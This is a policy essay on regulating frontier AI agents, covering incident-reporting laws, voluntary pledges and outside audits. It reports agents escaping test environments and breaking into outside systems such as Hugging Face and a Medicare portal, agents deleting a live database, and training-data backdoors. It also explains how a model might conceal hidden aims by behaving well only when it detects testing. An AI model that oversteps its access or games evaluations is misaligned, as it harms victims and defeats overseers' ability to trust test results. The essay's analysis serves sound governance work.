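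These arguments work better for misuse than for agent risk. Hacking offences generally require a person who meant to break in, and the summer's incidents involved no such person. California therefore had to sue OpenAI under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, while Australia could only ask for the company's cooperation. If California wins, Delangue's position will look considerably stronger. Courts can make a company pay for a deleted database, but they are a poor remedy for the worst cases, such as a pandemic, because they can't undo the harm.

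Dalton's account does not explain why one of the world's richest AI companies had not dealt with dangers that he says were well understood. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that security specialists said in August that agents had escaped from tests before, but that they were surprised by how few controls the developers had for noticing escapes in real time. This supports Dalton's view of the cause but weakens his case against new rules, since a rule could require the security practices he recommends.

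### Too little is known about agents

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and campaign groups, advised governments to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules. Its paper *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (around 2025) recommends testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. It lists 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones for researchers to answer about what agents can do, how they affect society and which policies work.

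New rules can fit AI agents badly. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts systems by intended purpose, which doesn't suit many agents. A detailed agent law written in 2024 would probably have had similar faults.

But the Partnership on AI also reasoned that governments had time to prepare, because reliability and security problems were holding back adoption. Since then, agents have deleted a company's live database and entered a government portal. Sandboxes also produce evidence only about the systems that companies choose to submit. OpenAI's staff did not know that agents in their research environment were attacking Hugging Face, so they could hardly have shown a regulator the problem in advance.

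Thin evidence is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed rules on how to design an agent, but a weaker reason to avoid simple duties, such as keeping logs, that would make sense under almost any theory of why agents misbehave. The Partnership on AI sees the main challenge as how to govern agents while their effects are still uncertain, and it does not recommend doing nothing.

### Slow adoption has a security cost

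Banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable for longer if they have to wait for the most powerful security tools, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026). Attackers won't wait, and many defenders are also short of staff. The institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* cites a 2025 estimate that the world lacked more than four million cybersecurity professionals, and describes agents that sort alerts and isolate infected machines. The paper favours voluntary guidelines for each industry.

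The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, extends the argument to the armed forces and the rest of government. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood argue that faster adoption would make companies more productive, agencies more efficient and soldiers more lethal. They identify insecurity as the main obstacle and call the fears behind slow adoption legitimate. For example, they cite Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, who had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her entire inbox. They also cite an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in a model.

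Their own proposals include minimum security standards, which Congress could impose on all large AI developers within months of passing a law, and protection for employees who report security flaws. The best reply to the idea that rules slow adoption is that a binding standard might speed it up, since many organisations say they have delayed or abandoned agents because strong security standards are missing.

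This reply does not work for every rule. A compulsory waiting period before release would delay defenders as well as attackers, unless the defenders got early access. But fast adoption creates security risks too, because an agency that gives an insecure agent wide access to its systems also gives attackers another way in.

### Fifty sets of rules or one

In November 2025, President Trump called for a single national rulebook "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He objects that two large states could set policy for everyone. Small firms have the most to lose because a start-up with ten employees, unlike a large developer, can't pay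 lawyers to follow every state's rules.

However, most bills never become law, and revenue thresholds exempt small firms from most state rules on frontier developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state proposals for developers were mostly about transparency, and that no single state was about to set national policy. It named Colorado as the one state with a sweeping law, which Colorado replaced in May 2026 with a milder one based on giving people notice. Illinois has since gone beyond transparency by requiring audits, but only of large frontier developers.

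The complaint is fairer for small businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, since a revenue threshold for frontier developers doesn't protect them. Models are also a national product. Carnegie considers model development the strongest case for federal regulation, though it thinks overriding all state AI laws is probably unnecessary.

The administration has tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. Trump's order of December 2025 created the Justice Department's task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group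 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado changed its law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, so the legal question remains open.

Congress clearly has the power to override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect children. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, and Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, also want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

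A federal floor would not give companies the single standard they are asking for. California, New York and Illinois could each keep stricter rules, and somebody would have to decide which rules count as stricter. Suppose the federal law gave developers three days to report an incident and required a long report, while a state law gave them ten days but covered more kinds of incident. It is not obvious which law would protect people better.

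### Strict rules could help China

Thierer says the US would be shooting itself in the foot by letting states add costly rules during a race with China. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) argues that American fear of openly published models is causing the US to lose ground to China.

The argument is most persuasive against a halt by one country alone. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones continued, the most capable models would eventually be Chinese, and American officials would have less influence over their safety. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) also objects that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over advanced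 computing.

Dalton finds it odd that some of the people who want to slow down also warn against losing to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged developers in September to slow frontier development. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI backed him, while the presidential adviser David Sacks was dismissive. Wanting to slow down is compatible with worrying about China if everyone slows down together. Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause on condition that American and Chinese companies stop at the same time under terms that each could verify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But nobody had defined what would trigger such a pause or who would judge it, so it remains a distant prospect.

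Most of the rules under discussion are much milder than a pause. A large developer can publish a safety framework without delaying a model, whereas a licensing requirement could delay one for months. China also regulates its developers and requires a security assessment before many public launches, so a similarly strict American law would not obviously give China an advantage.

### Can companies' promises replace rules?

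People who oppose new laws often cite voluntary commitments as an alternative, because companies can update them as fast as the technology changes. The Future of Life Institute's index is a useful test of these commitments, though it grades companies, not governments. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety framework |
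|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose customers without making the world any safer, but it is also an argument for a law, which would bind competitors too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

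OpenAI's policy was to "halt further development" of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer wrote in *a big week for ai denialism* that the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet that description, but OpenAI did not reply when asked whether the attack met it. In August the company said it was slowing the release of its Astra model after tests found critical hacking abilities. This was a real sacrifice, but a smaller step than halting development.

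The overall grades are weaker evidence for regulation than the broken pledges. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the graders share its concerns. The grades also depend partly on how companies engage with proposed safety laws, whether they answer the institute's survey and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could lose marks for arguing against new rules. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, objects that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

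Mistral came last in the index despite being based in the EU, which has the strictest rules. A sceptic could also cite that result against regulation, but it is a poor test of enforcement because the graders' evidence ends two months before the European Commission could enforce those rules on developers.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and the surveys described earlier differ too much in method and definition to settle the question. They also disagree about why agents broke out of their tests. Many AI safety researchers blame the models' aims, while Dalton blames poor containment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground. The cause of the breakouts matters for policy because better containment may be enough only if Dalton is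 right.

The two had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies. But according to a review in Jotwell, they oppose only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

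The burden of compliance should be easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe. California's law has applied for eleven months, so researchers could ask developers how many staff work on compliance and whether it has delayed any launches. Good figures would help both sides, since opponents may overstate the burden and supporters tend to treat it as negligible.

People would still disagree about new rules if they had better figures. Two people could agree that a rule would delay new models by three months and remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but disagree about whether to adopt it. Someone who hopes AI will soon produce a treatment for a sick relative may accept more risk than someone who expects to lose a job to it. Others would object to state control of computing even if it had no other drawbacks.

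Public opinion gives only a rough guide to these values. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. Almost anyone can support "guardrails", including people who would be content with voluntary standards. Pollsters would learn more by asking how long a delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. They would also have to ask who bears that risk, because a developer that chooses to move fast gets most of the profit, while the organisations its agents break into never agreed to take the risk.

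## Would mandatory incident reporting close the gap?

If developers were legally required to report incidents, some warnings would come weeks earlier. But California and New York define a reportable incident so narrowly that their laws would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. None of the laws compared here requires a developer to warn an organisation that the developer's agent has broken into.

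### The steps of a reporting system

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that designers of a reporting system must decide which events people must report, what they must disclose, who must file and who sees the results. Any reporting deadline also needs a defined starting point, and someone has to turn the reports into lessons that other companies can use.

California's SB 53 is one example. When a developer's staff find that one of its models has caused harm, they decide whether the event meets the law's definition of a reportable incident. If it does, they have 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report can be very short, since the law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Members of the public can file reports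 too, but the office has to review only those from developers.

The California Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Nobody can obtain the reports under the state's public records law, but the office must produce an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

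Other developers could learn the most from an incident report, but the law gives the office no specific way to warn them. An annual summary may reach them many months late and without the technical details. Independent testers traced three of this year's break-ins to one testing vendor. A warning within days would have let all the vendor's other customers check their own set-ups.

When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. If it starts when a company concludes that an incident has happened, the company can delay it by keeping the investigation open. New York's deadline therefore also starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). In cybersecurity, financial firms have asked for a later start. ASIFMA's *Principles on Harmonising Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024),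 from an Asian industry association, would start the deadline only once a firm is reasonably certain that an incident has significantly harmed its systems. That spares firms from reporting false alarms, but it suits a company reporting an attack on itself better than one whose agent may have attacked someone else.

### What the laws count as an incident

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | First recipient |
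|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developer | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
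| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Developers that signed | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Operator of the affected network | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Cyberspace or sector authorities, and in some cases the police |

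The two American laws use the same definition, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* confirms. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights without permission that "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a term that covers only disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
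- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception clause can apply before something terrible has happened.

An earlier text of New York's bill, published by the State Senate, was broader. It covered a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", the critical failure of technical controls, and the escape of a model's weights. An event could qualify before anyone was hurt, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

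The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a failure that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment". A hiring system that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could qualify, though it would fall far below California's threshold. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized these terms because the Act leaves many of them undefined or vague.

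The Act contains two reporting duties. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that Article 73 covers high-risk systems, while Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office. The EU has postponed most rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, so the Article 55 duty matters more for now. The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

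China has the shortest deadlines, but they come from a general cybersecurity regime that took effect in November 2025. It covers events that damage networks, systems or data and harm the state, society or the economy, whether the cause was an attack, a fault or human error. Operators have to report only the larger ones. The lowest reportable class includes a leak of personal data on a million people or direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The victim files the report, so the rules don't oblige a developer to disclose what its agent did to someone else. The Interim Measures also require providers of public generative AI services to report illegal content and users who break the law to the authorities, which covers misuse much better than agent risk.

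### The Medicare breach under each law

Applying these rules to the Australian case is a thought experiment. New York's law had not taken effect, China's does not cover an Australian agency, and California's would apply only if OpenAI had trained the experimental model with more than 10^26 operations. Assume for the moment that every law applied and that the event qualified. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, which gives these dates:

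| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the intrusion |
| 14 August | New York's 72 hours end |
| 16 August | The Code of Practice's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach end |
| 26 August | California's 15 days end |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |

New York's reporting deadline fell 27 days before OpenAI's email, and California's fell 15 days before it. But OpenAI took 54 days to notice the incident, and a deadline that runs from discovery cannot shorten that period. A 72-hour rule that required notifying the victim as well as the state would have removed only about a third of the 84-day delay.

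The event probably did not qualify as a reportable incident in California or New York. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas the public evidence is about an attack on an outside organisation. Even if the agent had also misled OpenAI, someone would have to show that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to argue about a search for spending figures. New York's shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference. The earlier New York bill comes closer to covering the event, since OpenAI had not asked the agent to break in, but the company could still have denied that the episode showed an increased risk of critical harm.

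The European answer is less clear. The agent gained high-level access that let it write files to the server, according to Stone, so it might have done real damage to the portal. No one has reported that it caused any of the four outcomes in the Act's definition. The Code's five-day category includes cyberattacks, but the Code uses the Act's definitions for terms the Act defines. OpenAI, which signed the Code, could argue that a cyberattack counts only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. The Commission could reply that a separate category for cyberattacks would then have little purpose. OpenAI might also invoke the Act's exemption for research.

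Under rules like China's, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia. The agency had not noticed the break-in, so its four-hour deadline would not have started until OpenAI wrote to it. The portal held no personal data, so the incident would probably have been below the size threshold too.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Under the Code, a signatory's report should name the victim, but it goes to the authorities. California's office may share what it receives with American public bodies, and New York's may share it with "other governmental entities", which officials might read to include a foreign government. Data protection laws often require companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked, but the Australian government did not believe that the agent had reached any.

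A simpler rule would cover this case. A developer with good reason to believe that its agent had entered someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner within 72 hours. Nobody would need to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and the owner could start checking its server straight away.

### What aviation, medicine and cybersecurity show

Other industries have run reporting systems for decades, and *The California Report* draws on several of them. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, so a pilot can describe a mistake without writing directly to the agency that could take away their licence. Aviation schemes also offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report.

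Experience in medicine suggests that a legal duty to report is not enough on its own. Two federal health agencies jointly collect reports of possible vaccine side effects, but *The California Report* cites evidence that few people comply even when reporting is mandatory. A doctor may not know whether a vaccine caused a patient's fever, and gains little by reporting it. An AI company would have similar trouble telling why an agent behaved oddly, and a much stronger reason not to report it.

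According to the report, incident reporting works best when regulators and companies both want the problem solved, or when the law adds incentives such as legal protection. AI developers share some interests, such as learning when a testing vendor has misconfigured its internet access. But a break-in embarrasses the company responsible and helps its competitors, so goodwill will not be enough in the most important cases.

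One estimate says that administering and reviewing mandatory cybersecurity incident reports will cost CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, billions of dollars over ten years. *The California Report* judges that the benefits are likely to be far greater, given how expensive cyberattacks are. A reporting system limited to frontier AI developers would be much smaller, but somebody would still have to read and investigate the reports.

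The report favours mandatory reporting for developers, voluntary reporting for users and a narrow definition of an incident that officials widen as they learn. California expanded its own data breach law in this way through several amendments. The report also suggests that a state could excuse developers from mandatory reporting if they tested a model thoroughly before release and published a summary of the results. This suggestion is less convincing. It would reward testing, but the state would then learn least about the failures that tests had missed, which are the main reason to have a reporting system.

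Reports also achieve little if the recipients don't know what to do with them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points to international health rules, which require governments to pass on outbreak warnings within a fixed time. He also points to the standard classification of nuclear incidents, which lets officials in different countries understand a report at once. He proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers and governments file plans for specified emergencies. Such a plan might have brought news of the Medicare breach to the Australian prime minister's office sooner. Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents are harder to classify than reactor faults because they can spread from one field into another.

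### What incident databases can count

Few laws require AI incident reports, and the reports they do require are confidential, so most figures on AI incidents come from databases based on news stories. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to figures cited by Schwab and colleagues. Some of the increase may reflect more harm, but more people were also using AI and more journalists were writing about it.

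A database built from news reports can't include incidents that no journalist knows about, so the Medicare breach could not have appeared in one until about fourteen weeks after it happened. Deciding what counts as one incident is also hard. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people across ten test runs. A database might well list all nineteen as a single incident because the press covered them as one story.

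Incident databases also cannot show how often AI fails, since they do not record how many tasks it completed without trouble. Mandatory reports would have the same limitation unless developers had to disclose how much their agents were used.

Databases are more useful for studying what kinds of things happen. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three databases, including the OECD's, to find out how organisations and others respond to incidents. They represented each entry by one news article and used a language model to extract the responses described in it. They could classify 6,893 of the entries. Depending on the database, 77% to 81% of these included at least one kind of response missing from an existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risks. The kinds they added were restrictions and corrections, legal or regulatory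 action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

The study groups lawsuits and denials with repairs in the same set of additions, so the headline figure doesn't show how often anyone made a system safer. Popchanovska and colleagues say they did not check whether promised responses took place or worked. An article published the day after an accident also can't describe a repair made six months later.

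A reporting law can require that later information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code of Practice calls for a root cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the AI Office published even part of this information, researchers could compare how different companies fixed the same fault.

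### Near misses and the fear of too many reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent tries to enter a hospital's network and fails only because the password has just changed. Near misses can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. SB 53 and the EU's Act impose no duty to report them, according to a comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026) that Schwab and colleagues summarise. The comparison also found no way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The Code calls for near-miss data, but only as part of a report on an incident that caused serious harm.

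Critics reply that a wide definition would give officials too many trivial reports to handle. An agent that tries to open a locked file and gives up has arguably caused a near miss, and a large company's agents may do this thousands of times a day. *The California Report* notes that some earlier reporting systems had problems because their definitions were too broad.

The number of reports depends largely on how the trigger is worded. A trigger such as "entered or tried to break into a system belonging to someone else" excludes nearly all harmless errors, and staff can apply it without guessing at probabilities. If OpenAI had reported each of the 80 or more losses of control that California describes, a few competent people could have read them all. Companies could report the number of lesser events in a quarterly table, which would also reveal small faults that kept recurring.

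Britain is planning something similar for cyberattacks. Under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, operators of essential services would have to report an intruder who had gained enough access to do significant damage, even if the intrusion had had no impact yet. They would send a brief notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025). The first notice can be a few lines long, which addresses much of the complaint that paperwork distracts engineers during an emergency.

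### Publication, secrecy and security leaks

A detailed incident report could help criminals, since it may explain exactly how an agent got past a defence. A government office that stored hundreds of such reports would also be an attractive target. These are good reasons to tell the victim and the maker of the faulty software first, and to delay publication until the victim has repaired the flaw.

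They are weaker reasons for permanent secrecy. OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found more break-ins. A confidential report to an office in California might not have prompted that search. Annual figures without names or technical details would be even less likely to do so. With so few frontier developers, readers might still guess which company was involved.

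A law could set a different deadline for informing each group. The owner of the affected system would hear within days, other developers would receive a technical warning once it was safe to send one, and the public would get an account of the incident, with names, a few months later. A company could ask to withhold particular details but would have to give reasons. SB 53 already requires companies to explain, as far as they safely can, any redactions in the safety documents they publish.

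### Lawsuits and legal protection

Companies worry that their incident reports will be used against them in lawsuits. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether that principle will hold in practice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* recommends that policymakers offer liability, financial and regulatory incentives to institutions that report incidents early, before they have all the facts.

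The American state laws keep incident reports confidential but give developers little immunity. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, but the office that receives them must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties. This is nearly the opposite of the aviation model, where a separate body collects the reports. New York's law also gives victims no new right to sue, according to IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting*. The law requires both large and smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

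Full immunity would go too far, because a company could run a reckless test, report it promptly and owe its victims nothing. A legislature could protect the report while leaving the company liable for its conduct. Victims could still sue using logs and witnesses, but they could not use the report as evidence. The law could also protect only prompt reports, such as those filed within three days.

Such a rule would still do nothing about a developer that avoids looking for incidents. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor, with a penalty for missing incidents that a competent search would have found. According to Stone, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described having petabytes of logs to work through. Lawmakers would have to take that volume into account when defining a competent search.

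### One hub or many

From January 2027, a developer could have to report a single serious incident to California, New York and the EU, each with its own deadline. Both state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Congress has passed no such rule, and no statute backs the White House task force's October demand for immediate reports.

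A single national office would see patterns that separate agencies miss, such as five companies having trouble with the same vendor, but specialist agencies understand their own fields better. A medical regulator is more likely than an AI office to recognise that an agent's odd dosage advice could kill someone. *The California Report* recommends sharing reports with agencies that have the relevant expertise, and under Britain's bill, the National Cyber Security Centre would receive reports at the same time as the sector's regulator. Companies could therefore file a single report for several agencies to read.

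Similar arrangements between countries are a long way off, since only about a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference study have stable systems for reporting incidents. In the meantime, the specialist contacts that Qiao and colleagues suggest would be easier to set up.

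## Should testing and outside audits be mandatory?

There is a good case for requiring frontier developers to let outsiders test their models and publish the conclusions. The case for requiring models to pass a test before release is weaker, because tests can reveal a danger but can't prove that none exists. Most outside testing is currently voluntary, even though national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 rated testing above every other measure.

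### Tests, audits and licences

"Mandatory testing" can mean several things. The most common is testing by the developer, which knows the model best but also chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Government testers have no product to sell, and they can use secret knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons, to judge whether a model's answers would help someone build one.

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a company's safety claims are true and its practices are sound. An auditor might find that a model behaves well but that nobody reads the alarms from its monitoring system. Under a licensing system, a company needs official approval to release a model. Without this requirement, a law could force a developer to submit a model for testing but still let the company release it immediately after very bad results. China's security assessment for public AI services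 comes closest to a licence.

### Who tests now

| Tester | Access | Who pays | Who may publish | If a model does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Models before and after release, by agreement | Taxpayers | CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research | The developer decides what to change |
| AISI (UK) | Models before and after release, by agreement | Taxpayers | AISI and the developer | The developer decides |
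| European Commission | Can demand access, including to source code | The EU | The Commission | It can require changes, restrict the model or fine the developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR takes no fee | METR, though Anthropic can redact | Anthropic decides |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Newest models and their safeguards | Anthropic | Accenture, with tighter limits than METR | Anthropic decides |
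| Four organisations at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | METR takes no fee | Each organisation, though OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | OpenAI decides |

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what a thief could do with a stolen model, though it may overstate the danger from the version customers use. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI cannot require developers to fix the problems it finds.

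The centre has since become less open and probably less independent. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Officials at the centre were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

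Closer ties to the White House could help officials act quickly on an alarming result. But a testing body that can't order changes has influence mainly through what it publishes, and a political office may have reasons to keep an awkward result quiet. AISI can't order changes either, but it published a detailed account of the test in which Claude attacked a real software project.

Of the testers in the table, only the European Commission has a legal right to examine a model. It can use this right to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether a developer is complying with the AI Act when the developer's documents aren't enough to tell. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.

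When Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors. An unfavorable audit would embarrass a company and might help the state bring a case against it, but it probably would not keep a model off the market.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has given this access to six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact parts of them.

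Redactions can make an outside assessment much less useful to readers. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing. Readers have to take METR's word for the rest, which is better than having to take Anthropic's.

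An outside evaluator can find faults in a company's evidence even when it agrees with the company's conclusion. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on an internal survey with too small a sample, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded a pass and missed these faults.

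OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to check whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
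- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks it falls short of what OpenAI promised in September.

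Other researchers agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That answer is fair for a pilot, but it also supports the case for a legal standard, because a company that writes the terms of its own inspection can narrow them when the results become uncomfortable.

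The comparison with bank examiners has the same weakness, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could replace a regulator, but they don't make its findings worthless. Its review of the Opus 4.6 report was quite critical.

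### What a good result cannot prove

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the main technical objection to relying on tests. Most tests are behavioural, which means testers give a model tasks and record what it does. If one model has a hidden aim but behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, and another has no such aim, testers will record the same behaviour from both and can't tell them apart.

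Tests can miss rare failures even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If testers run 1,000 tasks without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, provided the tasks resemble real use. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures a day. Testers can't rely even on that limit if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

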